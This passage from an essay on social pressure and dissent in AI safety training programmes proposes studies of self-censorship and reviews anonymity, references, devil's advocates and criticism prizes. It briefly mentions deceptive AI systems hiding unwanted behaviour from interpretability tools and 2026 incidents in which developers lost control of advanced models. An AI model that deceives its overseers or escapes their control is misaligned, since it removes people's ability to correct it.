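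Ordinary trust could also explain Ravi's decision. Perhaps his mentor expected rapid progress in 2022, turned out to be right, and now expects AGI by 2031. With so much at stake, Ravi has a strong reason to check her argument before he follows it. His willingness to give up a doctorate suggests that he isn't just pretending, and trust is probably the better first guess about why he expects AGI soon. Williams's account is more plausible if he is more certain than the decision requires. It may also become more plausible after he gives up the doctorate, because he then has a reason to want short timelines to be right even if nobody rewards him for saying so.

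### What anyone has measured in AI safety

No published study has measured whether rewards change what AI safety trainees privately believe. Programmes have better data on careers. BlueDot estimated that 18 of the 342 participants in its 2022 alignment course were already working on AI safety when it accepted them. By early 2024, it found 123 doing so roughly full-time. Some may have changed their minds about the risk, and others may have arrived convinced and needed only contacts and training. In *Thread*, an online discussion of the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, a participant recalled that the course spent little time on arguments for and against existential risk and so "didn't change my mind much".

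*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the survey of the Harvard audience, comes closest to measuring belief. The audience's median estimate began in the 40–60% band. After a talk, a two-sided conversation and questions, the median among the 89 people with matched answers was 70%. They answered anonymously, so they had little reason to pretend. But the survey had no comparison group, and nobody's fellowship or reference depended on the answer, so the rise could have come entirely from the arguments they heard.

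## How a study could tell these explanations apart

A comparison group would have shown whether the talk raised the Harvard audience's estimates, but not whether people followed the arguments, trusted the speaker or wanted to fit in. To separate such explanations, researchers need to look for something that would turn out differently under each one. In Hanna's case, they could look for these:

| Why Hanna says 30% | What researchers should find |
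|---|---|
| Shared evidence | Similar students outside the programme who follow the same research move as far as she did |
| Selection | Fellows' estimates hardly change during the programme, and students who left or never applied have lower ones |
| Deference | She gets 10% from the arguments she has checked, and 30% once she allows for her mentor's view |
| Self-censorship | She says 10% when nobody can connect the answer to her |
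| Rewards changed her belief | She says 30% even anonymously, but similar fellows with the same evidence believe less when their mentors reward a lower figure |

Deference and reward are the hardest to separate, because the person who writes Hanna's reference may also be the best-informed person she knows. Researchers could show each fellow an estimate from one of two real people, chosen at random. One is a forecaster with an excellent record and no influence on anyone's career. The other helps choose the programme's fellows but has no such record. Fellows who are looking for expertise should move their private estimates further towards the forecaster's estimate than towards the other person's.

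Most of these comparisons need more people than the field usually supplies. Researchers normally want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. Each group then needs about 15.7 ÷ d² people, where d is the difference in standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.3 takes about 175 people per group, or 350 for two groups, nearly three times the number of offers MATS made for summer 2026. Detecting a difference of 0.24, the size Braghieri found among students, takes about 270 per group. AE Studio reached about 125 alignment researchers, and the Summit survey had 59 leaders.

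### Answering with and without a name

The most direct test for self-censorship is to vary who will see a fellow's answer. In the first week, an outside researcher collects every fellow's risk estimate under a code instead of a name. Six weeks later the researcher asks again. This time half the fellows, chosen at random, know that their mentor will see the answer with their name on it, and the rest know that nobody at the programme will see theirs.

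Adjusting for each fellow's early answers reduces the number of people the study needs. If the early and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, it needs only about 63 people per group instead of 175. One MATS cohort of 126 would be just enough if everyone took part. However, some fellows may repeat their first answer to seem consistent.

Comparing the average estimates of the two groups could miss the effect. If half the mentors say 5% and half say 50%, named fellows might each shift towards their own mentor's figure and leave the average unchanged. The researcher should instead measure how far each fellow's answer is from their mentor's.

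Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that people misreport their views only if four conditions hold. They must have someone in mind, believe that this person could learn their answer, believe that the person prefers a particular answer, and expect to suffer in some way for not giving it. Anonymity removes the second condition. A third group of fellows could be told that their mentor will see their answers, but only after writing their reference. If this group answers as freely as the anonymous group, the reference was probably what worried the fellows whose mentors would see their answers before writing it.

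The study's main weakness is that it exposes fellows to the danger it is meant to measure. Lying to them about who will see their answers would be worse, so they must be free to decline. But the most frightened fellows are the most likely to decline, which would make the programme look safer than it is.

### Counting people who won't admit it

Researchers can also estimate how many people hide their views without learning who they are. In a list experiment, half the participants see a few harmless statements, such as "I have taken an online course on AI", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same list plus "I have told someone senior a risk estimate I didn't believe". If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.0, the added statement accounts for the extra 0.2, so about 20% of people have done this.

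This privacy makes the estimates much less precise. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, detecting a prevalence of 20% takes about 390 people per group. With only AE Studio's 125 alignment researchers, an estimate of 20% would have a margin of error of ±35 percentage points. Blair and colleagues recommend giving everyone two different lists, with the sensitive statement on only one. This roughly halves the variance, so about 390 people in total would be enough.

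A direct question may still work better than a list experiment. Blair and colleagues calculate that a list experiment has about 14 times the variance of a direct question asked of the same number of people. *Errata on Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* reports that, with 1,000 participants, the list experiment gives a better estimate only if direct answers are off by more than 5.6 percentage points. By the same formula, the threshold for 125 participants is about 16 points. Blair and colleagues found that the bias in direct answers is typically below 10 percentage points.

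Randomised response takes fewer people. Each participant privately flips a coin, answers honestly on heads and always says "yes" on tails. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 100 people, of whom 20 say "no". About 50 of the 100 should have got heads, including all 20 who said "no", so about 30 of those 50, or 60%, must have said "yes" honestly. If the true share of "yes" were 20%, about 40 people in 100 would say "no", and a sample of about 195 would usually be enough to distinguish that share from zero.

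But the method depends on people following the coin-toss rule. Suppose the true figure is 20%, and one in ten of those who get tails won't say "yes" to something they haven't done. Then 45 people in 100 say "no", and the estimate falls to 10%. In experiments that Bursztyn and colleagues review, fewer than 23% of participants trusted the method to keep them completely anonymous, although most said they understood it. Bursztyn and colleagues also found only two studies that compared list experiments with what each respondent had really done, and direct questions were more accurate in both.

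Neither method would detect a fellow if social rewards had changed what she actually believes, because she would truthfully say that she has never given an estimate she didn't believe.

### Either side of the admission line

Researchers can separate selection from influence by comparing people who barely got into a programme with people who barely missed. Conn, Lovison and Mo (2020) did this in *How Teach for America Affects Beliefs About Education* for a programme that places American graduates in low-income schools for two years. Each finalist received a score, and neither applicants nor staff knew where that year's cut-off would fall. Applicants just above and just below it should have been very similar, so a sharp difference between the two groups' later beliefs probably came from the programme.

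Applicants just above the line were only 30 percentage points more likely to take part than those just below it, because some people turned down offers and others got in with lower scores. Conn and colleagues therefore had to multiply the differences in belief by about three to estimate the effect of taking part. By this estimate, taking part made people 12 percentage points less likely to support expanding charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. It made no difference to their support for teachers' unions or performance pay. Teach For America therefore didn't simply turn participants into reformers, although critics had suspected it of promoting a particular view of school reform.

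An AI safety programme could survey all applicants when they apply, when the fellowship ends and a year later. Rejected applicants read the same news as fellows, so comparing the two groups would also remove the effect of public events. The study would need a large sample. If a fellowship moves beliefs by 0.3 standard deviations, but crossing the admission cutoff raises participation by only 30 percentage points, the difference in beliefs at the cutoff would be 0.09 standard deviations. Detecting that takes at least 1,940 people on each side. Conn and colleagues had enough people because they invited 91,752 finalists, of whom 19,332 completed the survey. MATS had only 2,203 applicants in total for summer 2026, and its mentors choose fellows individually, so there may be no clear cutoff.

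Drawing lots would be much more efficient. Suppose a programme can't choose between 60 applicants for its last 30 places, and picks at random. After six rounds it would have 180 people in each group, with nearly all the winners taking part and none of the losers. The result would apply only to borderline applicants, who may be more anxious to please than the obvious choices. Some losers would also join another fellowship and hear similar arguments there.

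Rejected applicants may have little reason to keep answering surveys. *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes*, another study of Teach For America, tested whether the response rate changed sharply at the admission cutoff. An AI safety study should run the same test and pay rejected and admitted applicants equally for responding.

### The same proposal with two conclusions

To find out whether dissent costs juniors money, researchers could write several grant proposals in two versions. Both versions would have equally good methods, writing and preliminary data, but one would conclude that AI systems often deceive their supervisors and the other that they rarely do. Each reviewer would get one version of each proposal, chosen at random, score it for competence and importance, and recommend whether to fund it.

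The field doesn't have 350 spare reviewers, but 60 would be enough if each scored six proposals, three of each kind, for a total of 360 reviews. Comparing each reviewer's scores for the two kinds would also cancel out differences in how generous reviewers are.

A gap in the scores wouldn't prove that reviewers punish dissent, because what they already know may give them good reason to doubt one of the conclusions. Reviewers should therefore score the methods before they see the preliminary results, and then say separately whether they believe the conclusion, whether the work is competent and whether they would hire the applicant. Refusing to hire someone who used sound methods is much harder to defend than doubting their result.

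Sending sham applications to a real funder would be unfair to reviewers and perhaps to other applicants. At half an hour each, 360 reviews would take 180 hours from senior people, whom MATS found to be in short supply. A sham proposal could also push a real one down the ranking. In a field this small, reviewers who learned of the deception might distrust applications from strangers, which would hurt the newcomers the study was meant to help.

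A better plan is to get the funder's agreement, tell reviewers that some of the year's proposals will be artificial, pay for their time and keep those proposals out of the real competition. Some reviewers will try to guess which ones are fake and take more care to be fair. A small gap would therefore be weak evidence that reviewers are fair, but a large one would be even more worrying.

### Asking what others think, more than once

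AE Studio's method, which asks people for both their own views and their guesses about the community's views, needs fewer participants because each person supplies both answers. About 90 people are enough to detect an average gap of 0.3 standard deviations between people's own views and their guesses. The field has already run one such survey but has not repeated it with the same people, which would show whether they correct their guesses as they get to know their colleagues.

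Researchers could also run an experiment with the results by showing the real distribution of opinion to half the participants first, then comparing what both halves say in public and in private over the next month. If learning that longer timelines are common changes only what people say in public, they had probably been hiding their views. If it also changes their private estimates, they may have been deferring to what they wrongly thought most people believed.

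A survey could measure deference more directly by asking people for both their own impression and the final estimate they would bet on. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* proposed this in 2021 and predicted that people's final estimates would be closer together than their impressions. Suppose five fellows' impressions from the arguments are 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%, but their final estimates are all near 30%. They would appear to agree, even though they judge the arguments very differently.

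Recent polls don't reveal much about social pressure. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to care about all sentient beings, ran two rounds of polls in 2026. Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward launched the first in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (2026), where they wrote that people they had talked to disagreed about where the alignment community stood. But the polls didn't ask voters what they expected others to think, only what they thought themselves.

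CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports a second round in which a panel of 14 researchers answered privately and the wider community cast 1,444 votes on 15 statements. In the community, 84% agreed that deceptive AI systems would be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, while the panel was much more evenly split. The panel may have known more, or people may sound more worried in public. The Effective Altruism Forum, which hosted the community vote, shows poll answers under voters' usernames. A developer explained in *DIY debate week* that an early version was anonymous, but that people took voting more seriously when others could see their choice.

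The panel was also an unusual group, with about five of its 14 members working mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, by one critic's count. Because the two groups differed in both who answered and who could see the answers, we can't tell from their disagreement how publicity affected the answers. CaML could find out by randomly assigning community members to vote with or without their names.

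Voters also interpreted the statements differently. One leaned towards agreeing that partially aligned AI would be "stable under reflection" because the world would probably survive its arrival. The organisers had meant to ask whether such an AI would keep its values. Someone else told CaML they would have liked to take part in the second round but didn't know how to answer, because their answers could be anything from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. Two people can therefore vote differently without disagreeing, and a researcher could mistake their confusion for suppressed dissent.

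Larger surveys reach more people but few from AI safety. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*) invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers in mid-2024 and analysed 4,260 responses, enough to meet any sample size mentioned here. But of those who answered a question about what worried them most, only 3.4% (about 125 people) named existential risk. The question also doesn't measure anyone's risk estimate. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about misinformation because she sees it every day.

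### Paying for accurate forecasts

Payment can help show whether people believe the forecasts they give in public. Researchers could first ask fellows to say at a group meeting how likely AI is to reach a certain benchmark score by next June. A week later, the fellows would answer again in private, for money, under a payment rule like the one Schwardmann and colleagues used with debaters.

Suppose a fellow privately thinks an outcome has a 40% chance but said 70% in front of her mentor. The rule pays $100 minus a penalty that grows with the square of her error, so she can expect $76 if she reports 40% and $67 if she reports 70%. Exaggerating costs her $9. A good reference is worth far more than that, so the payment will get her to report her real belief only if her mentor never sees the answer.

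If she still says 70% in private, she probably believes it, but we don't know why. She may have copied the figure from someone she trusts, and payment could encourage copying. Researchers should also ask what figure she would give based on her own reading.

The bigger problem is that a study can't award a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, so researchers have to use questions that events will settle soon. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, accuracy on such questions was almost unrelated to people's estimates of existential risk. Twenty questions about AI benchmarks also aren't independent tests of judgement, because a single breakthrough could settle most of them in the same direction.

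### Running a study in a small, fast-moving field

Removing names may not make fellows anonymous. If a cohort of 126 is split by five research areas, three regions and three career stages, each group has fewer than three people on average. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a finding that postcode, gender and date of birth are enough to identify 87% of Americans. An outside university should hold the answers, publish only totals for large groups, and avoid collecting details it doesn't need.

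It also matters who runs the study. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for the field, funded CaML's second round of polls. Nate Soares, who gave the Harvard talk, co-wrote *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which measured the talk's effect. Neither fact makes the results wrong, but a fellow may hesitate to say in a programme's own survey that the programme frightens her, and the programme may be slow to publish unfavourable results. Outside researchers could publish their analysis plan in advance and get written permission to release whatever they find. Teach For America has allowed research of this kind. Coffman et al. (2017) ran an experiment within its job offers and found that telling people about others' past decisions had a lasting effect on what they did.

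A programme can look persuasive just because sceptics leave it. Suppose 100 newcomers have an average risk estimate of 15%. Twenty of them think the risk is 3% and quit, and the other eighty average 18%. A survey of those who remain would show an increase of three percentage points, although nobody changed their mind. At Harvard, 40 people answered only the first survey, and the published comparison leaves them out. A study of fellowships should collect personal email addresses at the start and put as much effort into reaching the people who left as those who stayed.

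News can also change everyone's views at once. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the US security think tank IST, reports a 2026 survey of national security leaders. The survey closed before several incidents in which developers lost control of advanced models, and the lead author was sure that these would have influenced the results. In a before-and-after study of one fellowship, researchers could easily mistake a change caused by news for the effect of the mentors. They should survey fellows and the comparison group on the same days and record the date of each answer.

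A study should also record what respondents had just read and when they answered. When critics said that memos sent to Summit guests might have influenced the leaders' survey, an organiser replied in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* that many respondents had probably answered before reading them. Outsiders can't check this without knowing when each person answered.

### Results that should change people's minds

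Critics who think rewards distort belief should become less confident if fellows give the same estimates with and without their names, if reviewers treat both versions of a proposal alike, and if lottery winners and losers change their minds equally. But the study has to be large enough to rule out meaningful differences. With 175 people per group, a measured difference of zero would still be compatible with a true difference of about 0.2 standard deviations, nearly as large as the one Braghieri found.

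The explanation that agreement comes from evidence, selection and sensible deference would look less likely if fellows' answers were much closer to their mentors' when named than when anonymous. It would also look less likely if fellows privately followed the person who controls admissions rather than the better forecaster. A large gap between what fellows conclude from the arguments alone and what they finally believe wouldn't count against this explanation, because it includes juniors deferring to others.

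People who think the stronger pressure is against expressing alarm would have reason to reconsider if employees at AI companies sound no more worried anonymously than under their own names, and if reviewers in machine-learning departments score the alarming proposals as highly as the reassuring ones. A fellowship is the wrong place to test this claim, because those who make it mostly agree that people can express alarm there.

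## What training programmes, funders and forums can do for dissenters

Programmes can protect dissenters before these studies are done. Most of the measures are cheap, and some would help even if no mentor has ever punished anyone for disagreeing. But a measure that works against one cause of agreement may do nothing about another. An anonymous form, for example, helps Hanna if she is hiding her estimate of 10%, but not if the hope of approval has already led her to believe the figure is 30%.

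### References and applications

Hanna's mentor is the best person to answer her doubts, but also writes her reference. A programme could partly separate these roles by having another researcher read her work and write a second reference. Or the mentor could submit a final reference in week eight of a twelve-week fellowship. Hanna could then argue freely for the last four weeks. In the earlier example, a fellow spoke up only if she thought the chance of punishment was below 10%. If a second reference cut the harm from punishment to a third, that threshold would rise to 30%.

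Nobody has tested either arrangement in AI safety. Employers told MATS that they rely most on people who have worked closely with a candidate, so a stranger's reference would count for less. A mentor can also phone a friend at the organisation where Hanna has applied, whatever is in the written reference.

Hiding applicants' conclusions from reviewers would protect people before they have a mentor. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologist Michael Mahoney sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts with identical methods but different results. Reviewers were strongly biased against results that contradicted their own theories. Some journals now avoid this by accepting a study based on its plan, before anyone has collected the data. Anne Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that 44% of psychology papers accepted this way supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Researchers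 may choose riskier hypotheses for this format, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

It is harder to hide the conclusion of an essay on AI risk from reviewers than the result of an experiment, because the essay's argument reveals its conclusion. A programme could instead ask every applicant for the best case that the risk is 3% and the best case that it is 30%. Reviewers would then see how well applicants reason without learning which case each applicant believes. This favours people who enjoy debating, though, and hides information a mentor may reasonably want.

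Programmes need some shared aims. A twelve-week fellowship on preventing an AI catastrophe can't spend most of its time debating whether the work is worth doing. But it can ask fellows to commit to the work without asking them to accept a particular estimate of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 3% may still badly want to reduce it, since that is a 3% chance of killing eight billion people. A person who thinks the whole field is a waste of money would probably be unhappy as a fellow, but might be very useful as a paid reviewer.

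### Asking before the discussion, and publishing the answers

If people write down their estimates before a discussion, they can't copy whoever speaks first. This protects the group from information cascades and makes existing disagreement easier to see.

An experiment with 135 three-person groups suggests why the disagreement is worth finding. In *Dissent and Group Decision Quality* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked each group to choose among four job candidates. Members held different information and could identify the best candidate only by combining it. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever chose the best candidate. Groups that began with disagreement did significantly better, even when every member's first choice was wrong, mainly because they discussed the candidates more intensively. Groups with one dissenter did as well as groups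 whose three members each favoured a different candidate.

So Hanna's 10% could help the fellows at lunch even if the true figure is 30%. But the experiment didn't test whether writing estimates down first helps, and the exercise can't create disagreement among people who all learned their number from the same reading list.

Publishing what a community thinks can reduce pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what others privately believe. Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott tested this with about 500 married men in Saudi Arabia, most of whom privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. Telling them the true figure raised the share who signed their wives up for a job-matching service by about nine percentage points. Similarly, a fellow who learns that many colleagues share her longer timelines might be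 more willing to say so.

A survey could also have the opposite effect if it confirms that Hanna is in a small minority. If organisers publish only the median, it may become the new approved answer. The Summit survey's median of 25% makes Hanna's 10% look odd, but about a quarter of the leaders gave 14% or less. Programmes should therefore publish the full distribution of answers.

### Anonymous posting

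Cremer and Kemp considered publishing *Democratising Risk* anonymously but decided against it. After it came out, some people privately told them that they agreed with it but asked not to be named. Anonymity would have let these sympathisers express their agreement publicly.

Readers can take anonymous critics seriously. The 2022 effective altruism criticism contest gave $5,000 each to an anonymous evaluation of Animal Charity Evaluators and an anonymous critique of the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Centre, a non-profit, runs the movement's main forum and had staff connected to the judging panel. Another anonymous author won $1,000 for an essay on hiring.

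A junior researcher can't put an anonymous post on her CV, and in a small field the details that make a complaint convincing may identify her. Anonymity also protects people with a grudge or an undisclosed interest in a rival organisation. Readers can check an anonymous argument, but they can't check a claim such as "my mentor told me not to publish this". A forum could have a moderator confirm privately that the author was at the programme, much as the organisers of the February 2026 letter verified employees who signed anonymously. The author would then have to trust the moderator, who may know her mentor.

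### Sincere dissenters and assigned ones

Some programmes might prefer to appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the group whatever they personally think. This seems safe for juniors, since nobody can blame them for arguing a position they were assigned. But people seem to learn less from a devil's advocate than from someone who actually disagrees with them.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, describes two experiments on dissent in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In one, four people sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. They could choose among eight amounts, from under $75,000 to over $525,000, and all four favoured less than $150,000. Each person saw messages that seemed to come from the other three but that the researchers had written. In some groups everyone appeared to agree.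 In others one person appeared to argue for high compensation, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, with identical wording in both cases.

Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more ideas of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons why they had been right.

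Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tried to make a devil's advocate as convincing as possible. Groups spent eight rounds on a management problem while an accomplice typed objections from a script. The accomplice was either a sincere dissenter or a devil's advocate. Some groups with an advocate knew that the advocate privately agreed with the script, some knew that the advocate disagreed with it, and some didn't know either way. Only sincere dissent led people to produce more and better solutions. Even an advocate known to agree with the script had no clear effect, perhaps because people don't expect to change the mind of someone who is acting.

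Nemeth had doubted devil's advocacy for years before running the first experiment, but other researchers have found something similar. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups that really disagreed were less likely to look only for information that suited them, and this disagreement helped more than appointing a devil's advocate. But Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, found that devil's advocacy made groups less likely to keep putting money into a losing option if their members had disagreed to begin with. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, describes the research on the technique as mixed.

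A fellowship would therefore do better to invite someone who really thinks the risk is 3% than to ask a fellow to pretend. The visitor doesn't need a reference from anyone in the room. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth points out that a majority's power depends on unanimity, so one challenger makes it easier for others to speak even if the challenger is wrong. Hanna's estimate of 10% will sound moderate after the visitor has defended 3%.

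Software could also supply the objections. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) describes an experiment with 12 groups, each with three people in senior roles and one in a junior role. When an AI devil's advocate raised counterarguments, everyone, especially the juniors, was more satisfied with the discussion and its outcome. Satisfaction is a much weaker test than the quality of people's solutions.

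A related experiment suggests that AI support for dissenters can backfire. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), juniors' average rating of how safe they felt was 4.25 without AI, 4.08 when an AI supplied counterarguments and 3.17 when an AI mediated for the dissenters. They also felt more marginalised with the mediator (4.42, up from 3.46). Individual ratings varied a lot, with standard deviations of about 2, so the drop from 4.25 to 4.08 means little. The larger drop, to 3.17, is a reason to try such a tool on a few groups before giving it to a whole cohort.

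### When people feel safe to speak

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can take social risks, such as admitting a mistake or asking an awkward question. Amy Edmondson, who developed the idea, studied 51 teams at a furniture manufacturer in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999). Employees rated statements about their team, such as that it held mistakes against people. Members of teams that felt safer were more likely to ask for feedback and discuss errors, and teams that did this more performed better. The study was observational, so some teams may have felt safe because they were already doing well.

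In her earlier study of eight hospital units, those with better teamwork had higher recorded rates of medication errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to report them. If a fellowship makes dissent safer, staff who count complaints should likewise expect more objections at first, and they shouldn't take the increase as a sign that the culture is getting worse.

Mentors can help, for example by describing a forecast they got badly wrong or thanking a fellow for an objection in front of the others. *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups* reports that students benefit more intellectually from dissent when their group is accepting, and suggests training groups in ground rules that encourage acceptance. But a pleasant atmosphere may mislead fellows if the mentor still gives dissenters lower marks for "mission alignment". *Unsafe at any AUC*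 (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, similarly argues that a good safety culture makes it legitimate for a junior pilot to override a senior one, but that whether speaking up changes anything depends on who has authority and what the organisation rewards.

### Arguing for a view you don't hold

Suppose Hanna writes an essay defending 10% and adds that she is only exploring the argument. If readers accept this disclaimer, she can publish her real opinion without anyone knowing she holds it. Philosophers still debate whether readers should accept it.

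Alexandra Plakias argues in *Publishing Without Belief* (2019) that there is nothing wrong with publishing philosophical work you don't believe. An argument is just as good or bad whatever its author thinks, and a field may benefit if someone defends positions that nobody currently holds. Basu (2024), in *Against Publishing Without Belief*, replies that research communities do better when authors are committed to what they argue in print. She worries that when careers depend on publications, researchers have a reason to write whatever looks new. One study she cites found that words such as "novel" and "groundbreaking" became 880% more common in biomedical abstracts over four decades. Dropping the expectation of belief would remove one of the few restraints on chasing novelty.

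Nemeth's experiments partly support Basu, since people thought harder about an objection when they believed the objector meant it. But a rule requiring sincerity would be hard on juniors. Hanna would have to reveal her estimate or not write the argument, and the people with the most to lose would more often stay silent. Inviting authors to state their confidence seems a reasonable compromise, though it would not fully protect those who decline. Once most sincere authors state their confidence, leaving it out will start to look like an admission.

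Some people would go further and pay for unpopular arguments. In a LessWrong discussion, one participant pointed out that everyone with a job in AI safety has a reason to argue that it matters, while hardly anyone has a reason to argue the reverse. The participant proposed a prize for essays on why we needn't worry. Another replied that people who get rich by building AI have incentives to dismiss the danger, and that these seem ten times stronger.

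### Prizes for criticism

Effective altruists and Open Philanthropy have both tried paying for criticism on a large scale.

| | Effective altruism criticism contest, 2022 | Open Philanthropy AI worldviews contest, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 341 | 135 |
| Winning entries | 31 | 6 |
| Prize money | $120,000 | $225,000 |
| Top prizes | $25,000 for a pair of essays, and two of $20,000 | Two of $50,000 |

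*Announcing a contest* gave the budget for the 2022 prizes as $100,000, and the judges spent more than that. The $25,000 went to Alex Bates for rebuilding and criticising GiveWell's model of how much good charities do. Jennifer Lin won $20,000 for a critical review of Cotra's report on AI timelines, a standard reference for the people giving out the money. Haydn Belfield won $5,000 for warning that well-meaning people might wrongly convince themselves they are in a race to build advanced AI.

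The contest's clearest practical effect came from an entry that won only $1,000, in which Joel McGuire, Samuel Dupret and Michael Plant argued that GiveWell had overestimated the lasting benefits of treating children for parasitic worms. GiveWell agreed that it should account for the benefits fading, and said that doing so earlier would have redirected $2 million to $8 million in grants. The contest therefore helped correct a mistake worth many times its prize fund. But an organisation can fix this kind of mistake in a spreadsheet, without changing who makes the decisions.

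Cremer wanted deeper changes that would make effective altruism humbler and less centralised. Several months before the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major donor to the movement, she warned that power in the movement was "rarely examined". After the collapse, she complained in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), written for Vox, that effective altruists had welcomed criticism and then failed to reform. One forum writer made a related complaint about the contest, counting only four of its 31 winners as criticism of effective altruism itself. Most of the others criticised particular calculations, organisations or ideas.

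In *What I learned from the criticism contest*, a judge who read 170 entries reported that many repeated points critics had been making since 2011. The judge thought this could mean that the movement ignores its critics, that critics don't read each other, or that there are only so many criticisms to make. The judge also argued that fundamental criticism rarely changes readers' minds at first. It helps them notice a problem slightly sooner the next time it comes up, and after about three years they think differently and have forgotten why.

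That is believable, but outsiders can't tell slow change that leaves no trace from no change. Organisers could make change visible by replying publicly to each winning entry, stating what they accept, what they reject and who will do what by when. The 2022 organisers did something like this once. They awarded $1,000 to a private critique of an organisation and encouraged its author, Nuño Sempere, to publish it if the organisation hadn't addressed the main claims within twelve months. They were also starting a public "bug tracker" to keep valid criticisms in view.

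Open Philanthropy's contest directly addressed fashionable beliefs about AI. Schukraft writes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that it sought new considerations that could change the funder's views on timelines and catastrophic risk. One of the $50,000 prizes went to an argument that financial markets don't expect transformative AI within thirty years, and a $37,500 prize went to an essay that put the chance of deceptive AI arising by default below 1%. Schukraft warned that the judges didn't endorse everything in the winning entries and that another panel could reasonably have chosen differently.

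In the forum discussion under *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI*, readers asked what had changed, and the organiser answered that the entries hadn't collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". One reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy had promised to reward essays that shifted a judge's probabilities or clarified a concept, and asked which essays had done so. Another was upset because the prizes made it look as if the funder was becoming less worried just as the danger was growing. Neither the announcement nor the discussion mentions a grant decision that changed because of the contest.

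Open Philanthropy's earlier grant to the Forecasting Research Institute is a better sign of tolerance than a prize. The funder did give the institute a separate $75,000 prize for the 2022 tournament, which Schukraft called the best recent challenge to the funder's views on AI. But well before that, two months after the tournament ended, it had recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's future research. A three-year grant does more than recognise a well-written piece of dissent, because it lets the dissenters hire people.

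Prizes also tend to go to people who are already good at writing essays. After an earlier series of prizes for alignment research, a participant guessed that about 30 newcomers had given up because the first winners looked too polished to compete with, and admitted feeling the same way. The organiser concluded that small, steady payments for studying and mentoring might work better for beginners.

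Contests can also turn disagreement into a performance. The judge who read 170 entries noticed that people had presented ordinary disagreements and small improvements as "capital-c Criticisms", which made them sound needlessly hostile. Zvi Mowshowitz won $1,000 for *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest*, which attacked the contest's own assumptions. If the rewards for contrarian essays were large enough, an ambitious student whose own estimate was 30% might start defending 3%, and honest sceptics would begin to sound as if they were arguing for the money. Funders can reduce this danger by paying people who find errors in either direction.

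### Other sources of money, and a way out

If there were more funders, dissenters would risk less by displeasing any one of them, provided the funders didn't all take the same advice. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, use the history of stomach ulcers to show what a field can lose when nearly everyone backs the same idea. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and most researchers turned to stomach acid. A few kept working on bacteria, and in 1984 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren published strong evidence that bacteria were a cause. If one cautious committee had controlled all the money, it might reasonably have ended that work in the 1960s. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that conservative grant makers tend to favour safe proposals that don't challenge the status quo.

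The ulcer case is famous because the minority view turned out to be right. Most unpopular hypotheses are unpopular for good reasons, so a funder should probably give them a small, protected share of its budget rather than an equal one. New funders can also have their own favourite subjects, so a student who escapes one funder's preference for short timelines may only find another funder with a different preference.

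Grants can also make it financially easier to stop agreeing. Ravi, who gave up a doctorate because he expected AGI by 2031, now has a reason to keep expecting it. A programme could offer three months' stipend to anyone who decides to leave the field, with no explanation required. At MATS's rate of $6,400 a month, that is $19,200 each, or about $250,000 if 13 of 126 fellows took it. Nobody has published a trial of this in AI safety. Some of the money would go to people who were leaving anyway, and turning it down could become a way to show devotion. Funders should avoid paying people specifically for announcing a change of mind, because that would give them a reason to feign a new belief.

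The Epoch dispute suggests a cheaper protection for people who want to stay. A grant agreement could state that the recipient must deliver the promised work but may reach any conclusion, so that researchers needn't worry about repayment when the evidence leads them to a conclusion they didn't expect.

### A proposed code for safety research

In July 2026, Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University published *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, the most detailed recent attempt to write scepticism into the field's rules. It sets out eight principles for journals, funders and laboratories to adopt. Researchers making important safety claims would register their hypotheses in advance, report failed experiments, disclose their funding and conflicts of interest, and get at least one independent team to try to disprove the result. The duties grow with the stakes, so someone exploring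 an early idea would mainly have to label guesses as guesses, while a company using research to justify releasing a model would have to meet nearly all of them.

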